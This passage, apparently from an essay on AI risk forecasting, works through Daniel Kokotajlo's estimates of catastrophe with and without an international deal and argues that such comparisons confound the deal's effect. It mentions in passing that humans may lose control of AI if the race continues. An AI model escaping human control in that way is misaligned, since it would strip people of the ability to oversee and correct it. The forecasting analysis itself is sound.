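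Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if his team's deal happens. He hasn't given an exact figure for the risk without a deal, but he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the current race continues. If the risk without a deal is 60%, the overall risk is 58% at the low end of his team's odds for the deal (5%) and 51% at the high end (20%). Quadrupling the chance of the deal lowers the overall risk by only about seven percentage points, because most of the risk comes from futures without one.

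The difference between the risk with a deal and the risk without one may also overstate the deal's effect. Governments are probably more likely to agree if AI improves slowly and its dangers are easy to see, and both conditions would make AI safer even without a deal. To estimate the deal's effect, a forecaster should compare two scenarios with the same governments and the same pace of progress that differ only in whether the governments sign.
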